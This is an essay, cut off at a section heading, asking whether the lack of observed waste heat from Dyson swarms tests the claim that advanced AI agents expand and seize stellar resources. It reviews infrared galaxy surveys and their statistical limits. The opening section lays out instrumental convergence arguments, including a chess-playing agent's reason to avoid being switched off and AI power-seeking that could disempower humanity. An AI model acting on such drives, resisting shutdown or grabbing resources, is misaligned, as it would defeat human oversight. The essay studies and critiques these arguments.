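# What the absence of visible astroengineering shows about whether advanced agents expand

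## The expansion claim and what it predicts about the sky

Astroengineering is hypothetical construction on the scale of planets, stars or whole galaxies. Humans have built nothing of the kind, and astronomers have found no sign that anyone else has. The form astronomers discuss most is the Dyson sphere, a collection of structures around a star that intercepts a notable share of its light. These structures would give off heat, which astronomers can search for with infrared telescopes around single stars and across whole galaxies. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies and found no trace of this heat in any of them.

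Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that almost any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its ultimate goals, would perfect its technology, gather the energy of stars and spread outward. If they are right, and if such agents have arisen elsewhere, parts of the sky should glow in the infrared from their waste heat. This gives us something like an observational test of a claim about superhuman agents that we normally couldn't check. But the missing heat could also mean that no such agents exist.

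### The convergence thesis

The argument starts from an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A robot whose only goal is to win chess games has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could then win no more games, and a reason to acquire more computing power, since that would help it win more. The same reasoning applies to other goals. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (transcript 2009), Omohundro named space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost any goal. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that because most resources are in space, such systems will seek to explore it and to reach each region before anyone else does.

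The best-known form of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These goals include self-preservation and greater intelligence, but the two that matter for astronomy are better technology and more resources.

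Bostrom uses "better technology" to mean more efficient ways of turning given inputs into whatever the agent values. Such technology has drawbacks, and he grants that an agent may have good reasons to do without some of it. The case for pursuing it is clearest for what he calls a singleton, an agent that faces no serious rival and can set policy for its whole domain. A superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world, probably including the means to settle space. But a singleton that doubted its own stability, for example, might choose not to develop a technology that would help rebels.

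Bostrom argues that even a mind with no social world would have reason to acquire more than the hardware needed to run itself and perhaps a virtual reality. Much human accumulation is about status, but with mature technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose, including faster thought, longer operation, backups, defences and new lives. They also become easy to acquire. A self-replicating probe (or von Neumann probe) is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material, so an agent with this technology needs to build and launch only one to acquire a large part of the observable universe. The physicist S. Jay Olson, who models this kind of expansion, agrees in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) that it takes "exactly one probe", given good enough instructions.

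Because acquiring resources would take little effort, the argument also covers agents with modest aims. An agent that cares only about its home planet could still use the matter of other star systems to compute better plans for that planet and to build stronger defences around it. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking the count, with each check raising its confidence by a smaller amount. These returns fall steeply, but Bostrom argues that as long as they stay above zero and acquiring resources requires no sacrifice, the agent has a reason to continue.

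Impatience is less of a brake than one might expect. An agent that discounts the future at a steady rate puts almost no present value on a star it will reach in a hundred million years. It puts just as little on the cost of the probe it will send then, so the bargain stays as good as it ever was. (The first probe is different, since the agent has to pay for its development now. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why a singleton might never develop a technology at all.)

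Bostrom concludes that a superintelligent singleton with any of an extremely wide range of goals would send probes in all directions. Its infrastructure would spread outward as a sphere at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe put everything further away out of reach. He adds that comparable rivals could change the calculation in ways nobody yet understands well.

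Bostrom's paperclip agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it takes whichever action has the best probability-weighted result by the standard of its goal. It keeps checking its count only while using extra resources sacrifices nothing it cares about and no other action scores higher. It would stop early if it mildly disliked disturbing other planets, or if it were content with 99.9 percent confidence in its count. The example establishes that a small goal doesn't guarantee small resource use, but not how many real agents would lack any such reason to stop.

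### Three strengths of the claim

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), pointing out that Bostrom's definition combines two claims that need separate support. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may decline to pursue one at the expense of the others.

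Even if Goal Pursuit is true, agents might pursue such things only to a limited degree, just as most people want some money but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Arguments that AI will seize power need a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that many agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that the leading informal and mathematical defences of convergence fail to establish anything this strong.

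Thorstad's concern is the danger to humanity, but the same distinctions apply to space. Resources might be useful for most goals, and most advanced agents might also pursue them. Observations of the sky could test a claim stronger than either of these, that almost any advanced agent would capture stellar energy and spread without limit. This expansion claim goes beyond Bostrom's text, whose argument concerns singletons.

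An agent's pursuit of energy does not by itself predict anything visible from another star. Humans pursue energy with some determination, but by the figures in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (Wright, Griffith and colleagues, 2014), they use about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts. That is one ten-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, and it brightens the planet's infrared glow by about 0.01 percent. A survey like those humans have carried out would not detect that from another star.

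The parallel with Thorstad's case is imperfect in two ways. First, a lifeless star system has no equivalent of a bank's depositors, so concern for others would restrain expansion less than it restrains theft. Second, an agent could take complete control of its home planet and then stop, which would be a catastrophe for the inhabitants but would leave the sky unchanged. Failed searches for astroengineering are therefore evidence about the expansion claim, and only very indirectly about whether a powerful AI would be dangerous on its home planet.

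### Dyson spheres and waste heat

The physicist Freeman Dyson reached a similar prediction half a century before Bostrom, from the growth of population and industry. His paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960) notes that growth of 1 percent a year multiplies an economy by a trillion in about 3,000 years, a short time compared with the life of a star. A species growing at that rate soon reaches the limits of its planet. The largest supplies of energy and matter left in a system like ours are the Sun's output and Jupiter's mass, and Dyson argued that using them was not absurd. Taking Jupiter apart would require about as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Its material could form a shell two to three metres thick around the Sun, at twice the Earth's distance, which would be thick enough to live in and to hold the machinery for collecting sunlight.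 From outside, the star would look like a dark object at 200 to 300 kelvin, radiating in the infrared at wavelengths near 10 microns, about twenty times as long as those of visible light.

Readers took the sphere for a solid shell, and many still do. Dyson corrected them the same year, explaining that he meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, as the astronomer Jason Wright recounts in his review *Dyson Spheres* (2020). Wright also calculates that, to avoid buckling under the star's gravity, a rigid shell ten metres thick would need a material about a billion times stiffer than any known. A swarm avoids the problem because each piece is in orbit.

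The heat follows from conservation of energy, whatever the swarm is for. Wright and colleagues write the balance as

α + ε = γ + ν

with every term expressed as a fraction of the available starlight. Here α is the covering fraction, the share of the starlight that the technology intercepts, and ε is power from other sources, such as nuclear reactors. On the other side, γ is the heat that leaves as infrared radiation, and ν is energy that leaves in some other form, for example as a laser beam. If ε and ν are small, then γ equals α: the swarm radiates as much as it collects. Computation, manufacturing and life support all end as heat.

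Wright finds that a swarm could not avoid emitting waste heat by storing the energy, because the available stores are far too small. In under a thousand years the Sun puts out enough energy to separate all of Jupiter's atoms and throw them out of the solar system, so a swarm that kept storing energy for millions of years would overheat or blow itself apart. In principle, an agent could emit less heat by beaming the energy away or turning it into matter or antimatter. But a swarm in a steady state that does ordinary work has to give off the energy it collects as waste heat.

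The temperature of that heat depends on the size of the sphere. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A full sphere of radius R has to radiate the star's whole luminosity L from an area of 4πR², so

T = (L / 4πσR²)^¼

The Sun's luminosity is 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. At the Earth's distance, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, each square metre of the sphere must radiate about 1,360 watts, and the formula gives a temperature of about 394 kelvin, or 121 °C. Temperature falls with the square root of the radius, so a sphere at a more comfortable 300 kelvin needs a radius about 1.7 times as large, which is (394/300)². Its emission would peak at a wavelength just below 10 microns. Dyson's own sphere, at twice the Earth's distance, would be at 278 kelvin.

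A builder can make a Dyson sphere colder by making it larger, but the sphere will still radiate the full power of its star. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) gives a radius of about 170 times the Earth's distance from the Sun for a sphere at 30 kelvin. That sphere would radiate at wavelengths near 100 microns, so a search tuned to 10 microns would miss it.

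Astronomers look for the heat more than for the missing starlight because even a partial swarm changes the infrared far more than the visible. Stars emit little at long infrared wavelengths, while an object at room temperature emits nearly all its radiation there. Wright and colleagues consider a civilization that uses 15 percent of its stars' light and radiates at 255 kelvin. The visible light drops by 15 percent, which natural variation could easily hide, but in their approximation the source becomes more than 500 times brighter at long infrared wavelengths. The practical difficulty is that dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared.

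Writers measure the size of such projects on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilization has an energy supply like humanity's. A Type II civilization uses the output of a star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a Type III civilization uses that of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Carl Sagan later added intermediate values with the formula K = log₁₀(P)/10, where P is the power in megawatts. Humanity scores about 0.7. At Dyson's growth rate of 1 percent a year, it would take some 3,100 years to reach Type II. Astronomers now often use Type III more loosely, for any civilization that spans its galaxy and uses a good part of the starlight.

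### From the claim to an observation

Between the expansion claim and a glow in someone's data lie several conditions, and all of them have to hold:

1. Civilizations arise in the region that the search covers.
2. They, or machines they build, become technologically advanced.
3. Those advanced agents expand.
4. They capture starlight where they go.
5. The heat is strong enough, and different enough from that of dust, for the search to detect.
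6. Light from the altered region has had time to reach the Earth.

Expanding and capturing starlight are separate conditions. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes machines that expand to preserve life and knowledge rather than to dominate energy supplies. Such agents could be spread throughout a galaxy that looked untouched.

The last condition matters little within the Milky Way, which light crosses in about 100,000 years, but it matters much more for distant galaxies. A galaxy 100 million light-years away appears as it was 100 million years ago, so observers on Earth cannot see anything its inhabitants have built since. Olson points out that fast expansion makes this problem worse. If probes left that galaxy for Earth at nine tenths of the speed of light, they would arrive about 11 million years after the first light from their departure, leaving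 observers only that long to notice the expansion. At half the speed of light, observers would have 100 million years. (Both figures ignore the expansion of the universe.) Any delay between the arrival of probes and visible construction would shorten the interval further.

The chain is easier to satisfy because it doesn't require most civilizations to expand. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, stress that a single civilization with self-replicating probes would be enough to fill a galaxy. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler used this argument decades ago to conclude that humanity is alone. Olson readily grants that most advanced species stay at home, since the few that expand would end up with nearly all the resources.

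A little arithmetic shows what a failed search can rule out. Let N be the number of civilizations that reach humanity's present stage, on average, in a region of the size searched. Let q be the expansion probability, the chance that such a civilization, or something it builds, goes on to expand on a cosmic scale. Let c, d and t be the chances that the expanders capture starlight, that the search could detect the heat, and that the light has arrived. The expected number of detections is then

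E = N × q × c × d × t

If civilizations arise independently of one another, the chance of detecting none is e⁻ᴱ, where E is the expected number of detections. When E is 3, that chance is about 5 percent, so a search that finds nothing makes values of E much above 3 hard to believe.

An empty survey counts against the chain as a whole, because it limits the product of the factors but not each factor separately. If c, d and t all equal 1, then E is 1 when such regions hold a million civilizations on average and each has a one-in-a-million chance of expanding. E is also 1 when the regions hold only one civilization on average, with some holding none and others two or three, and every civilization is certain to expand. The expansion claim is far from true in the first case and true in the second, yet both give the same 37 percent chance of an empty survey. In the second case, the survey comes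 up empty only if the region happens to hold no civilization at all.

### Weighing a null result

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a tenant wonders whether the kitchen smoke alarm, which has been silent all week, is dead. A working alarm goes off 95 percent of the time when there is smoke, and a dead one never does. If the tenant burnt the toast on Tuesday, the silence was 20 times as likely with a dead alarm (100 percent) as with a working one (5 percent). A tenant who had put the chance of a dead alarm at 10 percent should now put it at 69 percent.

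Now suppose the tenant was away and the chance of any smoke that week was only 5 percent. Even a working alarm would have had about a 95 percent chance of staying silent. The ratio drops to 1.05, so the 10 percent barely changes.

The sky is closer to a third case, in which the tenant doesn't know whether there was smoke. If the chance of smoke was 50 percent, silence raises the probability that the alarm is dead from 10 to about 17 percent and cuts the probability that there was smoke from 50 to about 13 percent. Most of the change is in the belief about smoke, which was less certain to begin with.

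In this analogy, smoke stands for other advanced civilizations within range, and a working alarm stands for the expansion claim. Someone confident that the nearby universe has produced many technological civilizations must count the missing glow heavily against the claim, while someone who suspects that humanity is the first in a very large region has little reason to revise their view of it. In both cases, the weight of the evidence also depends on d, that is, how faint a glow the surveys could have detected.

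## Infrared surveys of other galaxies

Astronomers know fairly well how faint an infrared glow they could have detected from other galaxies. A civilization that had spread through a whole galaxy would change the combined light of billions of stars, and general-purpose sky surveys have already recorded that light for a very large number of galaxies. Most of the searches use data from the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a NASA satellite that began mapping the sky in 2010 at wavelengths of 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns. These searches are difficult because galaxies also emit infrared light naturally.

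### Testing a galaxy for waste heat

The test starts from the energy balance α + ε = γ + ν, in which α is the captured starlight and γ the waste heat. Wright and colleagues devised this notation for a series of searches called G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies). They added T, the temperature of the waste heat, and named the set AGENT after its symbols. (ν is written as ν′ in the latest paper in the series, because ν also stands for frequency.) For a galaxy, α is the fraction of its total starlight that is captured. A value of 0.5 could mean that swarms cover half of every star, or that complete spheres surround the stars that supply half the light.

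When γ equals α, the light that reaches the Earth is

observed light = (1 − α) × starlight + α × thermal glow at temperature T

with the thermal glow scaled to carry the same total power as the starlight. An astronomer begins with a model of the galaxy's stars, takes away a share α of their light, and returns the same energy as the smooth infrared spectrum of an object at temperature T. This gives a predicted brightness at each wavelength. A computer then adjusts α, T and the galaxy's overall brightness until the predictions match the measurements as closely as they can.

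Wright and colleagues fitted a model containing only old stars and waste heat to an ordinary spiral galaxy. It matched the four WISE measurements almost perfectly, with α at 20 percent and T at 200 kelvin. For a lenticular galaxy, which has a disk but little gas, the fit gave 7 percent and 142 kelvin. Neither result is a sign of engineering, because the infrared light that the model treated as waste heat came from dust.

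In a typical galaxy, dust absorbs about half of the visible and ultraviolet light. Most of the grains are cold, around 20 kelvin, and radiate at wavelengths far longer than 10 microns. But sootlike molecules called polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons glow near 10 microns when ultraviolet light strikes them, and a swarm at room temperature would also be brightest near 10 microns.

Dust is especially easy to mistake for a swarm in two kinds of galaxy. In a starburst galaxy, stars form at a very high rate, and the hot young ones heat the dusty clouds around them. In a galaxy with an active nucleus, gas falling towards a central black hole heats a surrounding ring of dust to hundreds of kelvin. The ring's spectrum can be almost as smooth as a swarm's.

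Four infrared measurements often can't distinguish a dusty galaxy from one with swarms around its stars, but other observations can. Because most dust is cold, a dusty galaxy should be about a hundred times brighter in the far infrared than a swarm with the same glow near 10 microns. Sootlike molecules and silicate grains also produce recognizable bumps and dips in a detailed spectrum. Dust also reddens the light that passes through it. Hydrogen gas emits red and blue light in a known ratio, and a galaxy with enough dust to explain a strong infrared glow should show less blue light than that ratio predicts, while a swarm around the stars would not change the ratio.

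### Galaxies too dim for their mass

The first search of this kind relied on missing starlight rather than heat. In 1999 the astronomer James Annis used the Tully–Fisher relation, an observed pattern in which faster-rotating spiral galaxies are brighter. A galaxy's rotation speed depends on its gravity, which building swarms around its stars would hardly change. A galaxy whose inhabitants captured most of its starlight would therefore look too dim for its rotation speed. Annis looked for galaxies at least four times fainter than expected, which corresponds to an α of 75 percent or more, and found none among 57 disk galaxies and 106 ellipticals (for which Annis used a similar relation).

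Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2015), in *Extragalactic SETI*, repeated the test on a much larger catalogue. Calculating a galaxy's true brightness requires its distance, but the catalogue's distances assumed that each galaxy obeyed the Tully–Fisher relation, which would have made the test circular. To avoid this, they kept only galaxies in groups with at least three catalogued members and used each group's average distance. This cut the sample from 4,861 galaxies to 1,359.

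Eleven of these were at least four times too faint for their rotation. Four of them belonged to two small groups. In each group, the only other member was far too bright for its rotation, which had probably made the distance estimate wrong. None of the eleven had a shape or an infrared brightness that made it a strong candidate for astroengineering, and Zackrisson and colleagues think they all have ordinary explanations.

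The effective sample is smaller than 1,359, because many of the galaxies would have been too faint or too small to enter the catalogue if a civilization had captured three quarters of their light. Zackrisson and colleagues dimmed the galaxies artificially and found that only about 400 would still have been included. Dividing the eleven candidates by 400 gives their conservative limit, that at most about 3 percent of nearby disk galaxies host such a civilization. If all eleven are natural, the limit falls to about 0.3 percent, a figure they call tentative. The same reasoning applied to Annis's disk galaxies gives a limit of 4 to 6 percent.

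The test gets worse as a civilization captures more of its galaxy's starlight. At 90 percent capture, only 9 percent of the galaxies would have stayed in the catalogue, and at 99 percent none would. The test would therefore miss a civilization that did exactly what the expansion claim predicts. But because the method looks for missing starlight, it works regardless of what happens to the energy afterwards, including for swarms too cold for an infrared search and for civilizations that beam their energy away.

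### A hundred thousand galaxies in the mid-infrared

A heat search is best at detecting thorough capture of starlight. In the third G-HAT paper, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) searched all the galaxies that are large enough on the sky to appear as more than points to WISE. They estimate that about 100,000 such galaxies lie outside the crowded band of the Milky Way.

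Most of the work was cleaning the starting list of 202,851 sources, many of which were ghost images, halos around bright stars or patches of dust in our own galaxy. After removing these, they fitted each remaining source as an old elliptical galaxy with no dust, plus waste heat. This model is wrong for most galaxies, but they chose it deliberately so that all extra infrared light would count as waste heat from technology. The fitted γ is therefore an upper limit on the galaxy's waste heat. They then visually inspected about 4,000 sources with a γ of 0.25 or more.

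The final catalogue contains 563 red sources at or above 0.25, some of them nebulae inside the Milky Way. Fifty galaxies exceed 0.5, and none exceeds 0.85. The top galaxy, NGC 4355, has a well-studied active nucleus, and the third, Arp 220, is the standard example of a nearby starburst. Griffith and colleagues believe that all fifty are natural, but they did not verify this rigorously.

Some of the red sources had barely appeared in the astronomical literature. The paper's abstract lists 90 of these, and five that were new to science, while its conclusions list 93 and three. Most are probably small galaxies or merging pairs that are forming many stars, and nobody had yet studied them closely.

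The same measurements also limit power from sources other than starlight. If a civilization blocks no starlight and runs on some other fuel, its waste heat adds to an undimmed galaxy, so a given ratio of heat to visible starlight means more heat in total. A fitted value γ′ then corresponds to a true value of γ′/(1 − γ′), so 0.85 becomes 5.7. None of the galaxies therefore gives off more than 5.7 times its starlight as warm waste heat.

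A count of zero doesn't mean that the true share of such galaxies is zero. Suppose a fraction f of all galaxies host a civilization that the search would certainly detect, and the search covers N galaxies drawn independently. The chance of missing every host is

(1 − f)ᴺ

The largest f that one can reasonably still believe in is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent. Solving (1 − f)ᴺ = 0.05 gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For large N this is very close to −ln(0.05)/N, and since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95 percent upper limit is

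f ≈ 3/N

With 100,000 galaxies surveyed, fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 can host a civilization that turns more than 85 percent of the starlight into warm waste heat. The survey is less decisive between 50 and 85 percent, because fifty galaxies, or one in 2,000 of the sample, fall in that range, and the argument that their infrared emission is natural comes from outside the survey. The limit also assumes that galaxies are independent, which would be false if civilizations spread from one galaxy to another.

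If an average galaxy had produced one civilization like ours long enough ago, the survey would be strong evidence against the expansion claim, because fewer than about one in 33,000 of these civilizations could have gone on to fill its galaxy with warm swarms. But if only one galaxy in a million had produced any, the sample would contain 0.1 such galaxies on average, and an empty survey would be likely even if every civilization expanded.

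### Galaxies hidden behind a cold screen

Griffith and colleagues assumed that waste heat leaves at between 100 and 600 kelvin. Lacki (2016) questioned this assumption in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*. Much of a galaxy's light comes from stars far brighter than the Sun, including red giants hundreds of times as luminous. A swarm of habitats around a red giant would have to be enormous to stay at a comfortable temperature. If its walls were as heavy as a building's, the swarm could need as much material as a thousand Jupiters, about the mass of the star itself. Builders who wanted only energy could use far thinner collectors and would have no reason to keep them warm.

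A civilization could also get more useful work from the same energy by giving off its waste heat at a lower temperature. A heat engine that takes in energy at temperature T_hot and gives off waste heat at T_cold can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of that energy into work. The lowest practical T_cold in deep space is 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, which is faint radiation left over from the early universe. Lacki therefore imagined a civilization that fills its galaxy with artificial dust made of tiny antennas until the galaxy is opaque. This "blackbox" would radiate at no more than about one kelvin above the background.

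Wright and colleagues had already argued against very cold designs. Cooling the outermost surface of a swarm around a Sun-like star from 290 to 29 kelvin raises the maximum efficiency from 95 to 99.5 percent but requires 10,000 times the surface area. They expected builders to choose temperatures between 150 and 600 kelvin. Lacki's antennas weaken this objection because they provide a large surface area with little material. Since nobody knows which designs such builders would find practical, it helps to have searched at both warm and cold temperatures.

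The European satellite Planck mapped tiny temperature differences in the microwave background, so its data already covered the cold end of the search. A blackbox would show up as a patch slightly warmer than its surroundings. Lacki checked the sources that Planck had catalogued at 100 gigahertz and found none with the right spectrum. The search would have revealed a shrouded galaxy like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light-years. That volume contains about three million galaxies, so by the 3/N rule, fewer than one galaxy in a million can be a blackbox.

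Lacki concluded from this and the earlier null results that Type III societies "basically do not exist within the observable Universe", but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The observable universe holds at least a hundred billion large galaxies, so a rate just below one in a million would still allow nearly 100,000 blackboxes. The Planck result also applies only to galaxies whose builders have enclosed everything and cooled it almost to the background temperature.

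### Caps on 19,617 galaxies

More recent work has looked for smaller values of α. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, January 2026) sets an upper limit on the waste heat of each of 19,617 galaxies. The typical galaxy in the sample is a little under 300 million light-years away, which matters for models of how civilizations spread.

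For each galaxy, Huang and colleagues took the entire measured brightness at 12 and at 22 microns, added three times the measurement error, and treated the total as waste heat. At each of five temperatures from 150 to 600 kelvin, they calculated the total power implied by each wavelength and kept the lower figure. A swarm at that temperature could hardly be more powerful, because the galaxy would then be brighter than it is. At 300 kelvin, the median cap is about 540 million times the Sun's luminosity, or 1.8 percent of the Milky Way's starlight, which they take to be 30 billion Suns.

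They then applied the 3/N rule. For waste heat at 300 kelvin, 95 percent of the galaxies, or about 18,600, have caps below 6.3 billion Suns, which is 21 percent of the Milky Way's light. Three divided by 18,600 is 0.016 percent, so they conclude that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 can be turning that much power into such heat. At thresholds high enough to include the whole sample, the limit is 3/19,617, or about one in 6,500.

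The first of these figures has a problem. Huang and colleagues include a galaxy in N only if its cap is below the threshold. A galaxy that emitted more waste heat than the threshold would have a cap above it and be excluded, so finding no hosts among the 18,600 was guaranteed. The other thousand or so galaxies are bright enough in the mid-infrared that their caps can't rule out a swarm of that size. Dust is by far the most likely explanation for their brightness, and if it accounts for every one of these galaxies, the limit of one in 6,200 stands. The caps alone show only that at least 95 percent of the sample is below the 21 percent mark.

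At 300 kelvin, the loosest cap on any galaxy in the sample is 48 billion Suns, or 1.6 times the starlight assumed for the Milky Way. No galaxy in the sample can exceed that, so the count above this level is zero, and the limit of one in 6,500 needs no further assumption about dust.

The limit still applies only to the galaxies left after a first cut. Huang and colleagues had removed any galaxy whose infrared colours suggested an active nucleus or a starburst, and they acknowledge that this could also remove a Type III civilization. They report that leaving out the cut makes almost no difference to the limit. But this check would have come out the same whether or not the removed galaxies contained civilizations, because putting bright galaxies back into the sample cannot lower the number that have low caps.

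Curtis and colleagues, in the fifth G-HAT paper, published in August 2026, criticize the method on other grounds. The caps include light from ordinary stars, dust and active nuclei, so they cannot reveal waste heat. The percentages compare a typical cap for the whole sample with the starlight of one standard galaxy, instead of comparing each galaxy's cap with its own starlight. The colour cut also removes exactly the galaxies where waste heat would be hardest to recognize. The caps are useful as upper limits, but the 1.8 percent figure does not measure α in any particular galaxy.

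### Fitting all of a galaxy's light at once

Curtis and colleagues tried to improve on this by modelling all the sources of a galaxy's light. They used an atlas of 129 nearby galaxies of all types, with brightness measured in up to 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. Their model includes stars of different ages, gas, dust and an active nucleus, and can include a swarm. The swarm acts on starlight before it reaches the gas and dust, so the model accounts for how a civilization that captures more starlight leaves less to warm the dust, which reduces the dust's natural glow as the artificial glow increases.

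The extra bands help because astronomers can use visible and ultraviolet light to determine how many stars a galaxy has, how fast it is forming new ones, and how much dust lies in the way. They can then predict how bright the dust should be in the infrared. A swarm would show up as more infrared light than predicted, together with a shortage of starlight.

Curtis and colleagues added artificial swarms to real data to find out what they could detect. They made eleven versions of each galaxy's data, with α set at values from zero to 50 percent and the heat at 300 kelvin, for a total of 1,419 tests. They fitted each version with and without a swarm in the model, then compared the two fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that improves with a closer match and worsens with extra adjustable quantities. A detection required the swarm model to score better by more than 8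 points.

In elliptical galaxies, most of which are quiescent (old, with little dust and few new stars), the method detected half of the added swarms at an α of 4 to 5 percent, and all of them by 25 percent. In star-forming spirals, it detected half only when α reached about 20 percent. It reported no swarms in the tests where none had been added.

On the real data, the swarm model scored worse than the alternative in all 129 galaxies. It came closest in Mrk 273, a pair of merging galaxies with an active nucleus, where it was still 2.2 points behind. Curtis and colleagues also calculated how much waste heat could go undetected in each galaxy. For 29 quiescent galaxies without a dominant active nucleus, the median upper limit on α is 0.3 percent. This is lower than the 4 to 5 percent needed for a detection because ruling out a large swarm takes less evidence than detecting a swarm. For galaxies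 with heavily obscured active nuclei, the limit is much weaker, at 50 to 70 percent.

They then set a limit on galaxies in general with the exact form of the 3/N rule, where N is the number of galaxies in which they had recovered an artificial swarm of a given size. For an α of 25 percent, they recovered 112 of the 129 swarms. Since 1 − 0.05^(1/112) is 2.6 percent, fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies like these can host a swarm of that size at 300 kelvin. For an α of 5 percent, they recovered only 19, and the limit is 14.6 percent.

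These limits are much weaker than one in 6,200, but they are better supported, because Curtis and colleagues showed that their method could detect a swarm in an individual galaxy and then found none. A larger sample would tighten the limits, and they plan to extend the method to the roughly ten million galaxies with archived infrared data. This would reduce its sensitivity somewhat. With only the bands that wide-field surveys provide, the method could not reliably detect swarms in any type of galaxy below an α of 15 percent.

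The tests also showed that when a galaxy has a swarm but the astronomer's model doesn't include one, the fit attributes the extra infrared light to other sources. In elliptical galaxies with a strong artificial swarm, the estimated brightness of the active nucleus rose by up to a factor of a thousand. In the most massive of these galaxies, the estimated rate of recent star formation rose about fortyfold. An existing catalogue could therefore list a galaxy with a swarm as having an active nucleus when it has none. Astronomers could check with optical spectra, X-rays or radio observations, which usually reveal a real active nucleus.

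The opposite mistake is also possible with M77, a spiral galaxy about 45 million light-years away that has a bright active nucleus behind thick dust. When Curtis and colleagues fitted its total light without a swarm, they got an active nucleus about 84 percent as luminous as all the stars together. When they allowed a swarm, the estimate for the nucleus fell to about 2 percent, and the model replaced it with a swarm that had an α of 18 percent and a temperature of 478 kelvin. The galaxy's total light alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

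The location of the excess heat within a galaxy helps to identify its source. Waste heat from a galaxy-wide civilization should be distributed like the stars, while heat from a black hole should be strongest at the centre. Curtis and colleagues fitted the inner and outer parts of M77 separately. They found an α of about 24 percent in the centre and 10 percent in the outer disk, where the uncertainty was large enough to include zero. They attribute the remaining excess in the outer disk to light from the nucleus, about 5 percent of which spills outward because the telescope blurs images at 22 microns. This is strong evidence that the black hole is the source, but it doesn't exclude a small swarm in the disk. The method also works only for galaxies that appear large enough in the sky to separate the two regions.

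### What the surveys would miss

Even the best of these limits leaves room for a great deal of engineering. In a galaxy with the starlight of 30 billion Suns, an α of 4 percent, roughly what Curtis and colleagues could detect in a quiescent galaxy, corresponds to 1.2 billion complete Dyson spheres around stars like the Sun. In an equally luminous star-forming spiral, where the threshold is about 20 percent, the number is 6 billion. A civilization that enclosed only dim, long-lived stars, a strategy Lacki later considered, could occupy most of the stars in its galaxy while capturing little of the light. The surveys are thus much stronger evidence against agents that take nearly all of a galaxy's starlight than against agents that spread widely and take a few percent.

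The surveys could also miss cold swarms. The limits of Curtis and colleagues hold only above 100 kelvin. Below about 25 kelvin, a swarm would emit outside all of their bands, and the missing starlight would make the galaxy seem to have fewer stars. Lacki's result applies only within about a degree of the microwave background's temperature. Natural dust glows at the temperatures in between. A galaxy whose inhabitants captured half its starlight and released the heat at 40 kelvin could go undetected in all of these searches, because the heat would be too cold for WISE and too warm for the Planck search, and the galaxy would not be dim enough for the method Annis introduced.

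A civilization that burned another fuel on a galactic scale and released the energy as warm waste heat would stand out more than one that lived on starlight, because its stars would still shine. It would be much harder to notice if it released the energy as, for example, neutrinos, which pass through almost everything. A civilization that captured starlight and beamed the energy away would have more trouble avoiding detection. By the efficiency formula, a swarm at 290 kelvin around a Sun-like star must give off at least 5 percent of what it collects as heat, and the galaxy would still go dark in visible light.

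A civilization could also build machines to draw power from its galaxy's central black hole, and the result might look like an active nucleus. Wright and colleagues thought it unlikely that the known active nuclei are such machines. Active nuclei were most common billions of years ago and are fairly rare today, whereas the number of machines should grow as more civilizations reach their galactic centres.

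These surveys could not detect a civilization near humanity's present scale. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way, using their method on the region around the Sun. The astronomer could be confident of a detection only after humans had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light-years. Even if each of a galaxy's hundred billion stars had a civilization that used as much power as humanity does now, their combined waste heat would be only about one part in seven trillion of the starlight.

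## Searches around individual stars in the Milky Way

A civilization could surround its own star with energy collectors and never travel to another. A survey of other galaxies would miss these collectors, but astronomers in the same galaxy could find them by examining stars one at a time. A search of individual stars can therefore test whether advanced agents capture a star's energy, even if they never travel between stars.

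A search of individual stars can also find a civilization that has spread thinly. If such a civilization had enclosed one star in 10,000 throughout the Milky Way, the galaxy would look normal from outside, but the nearest 266,000 stars in current catalogues should include about 27 of the enclosed stars.

### How a partial swarm would change a star

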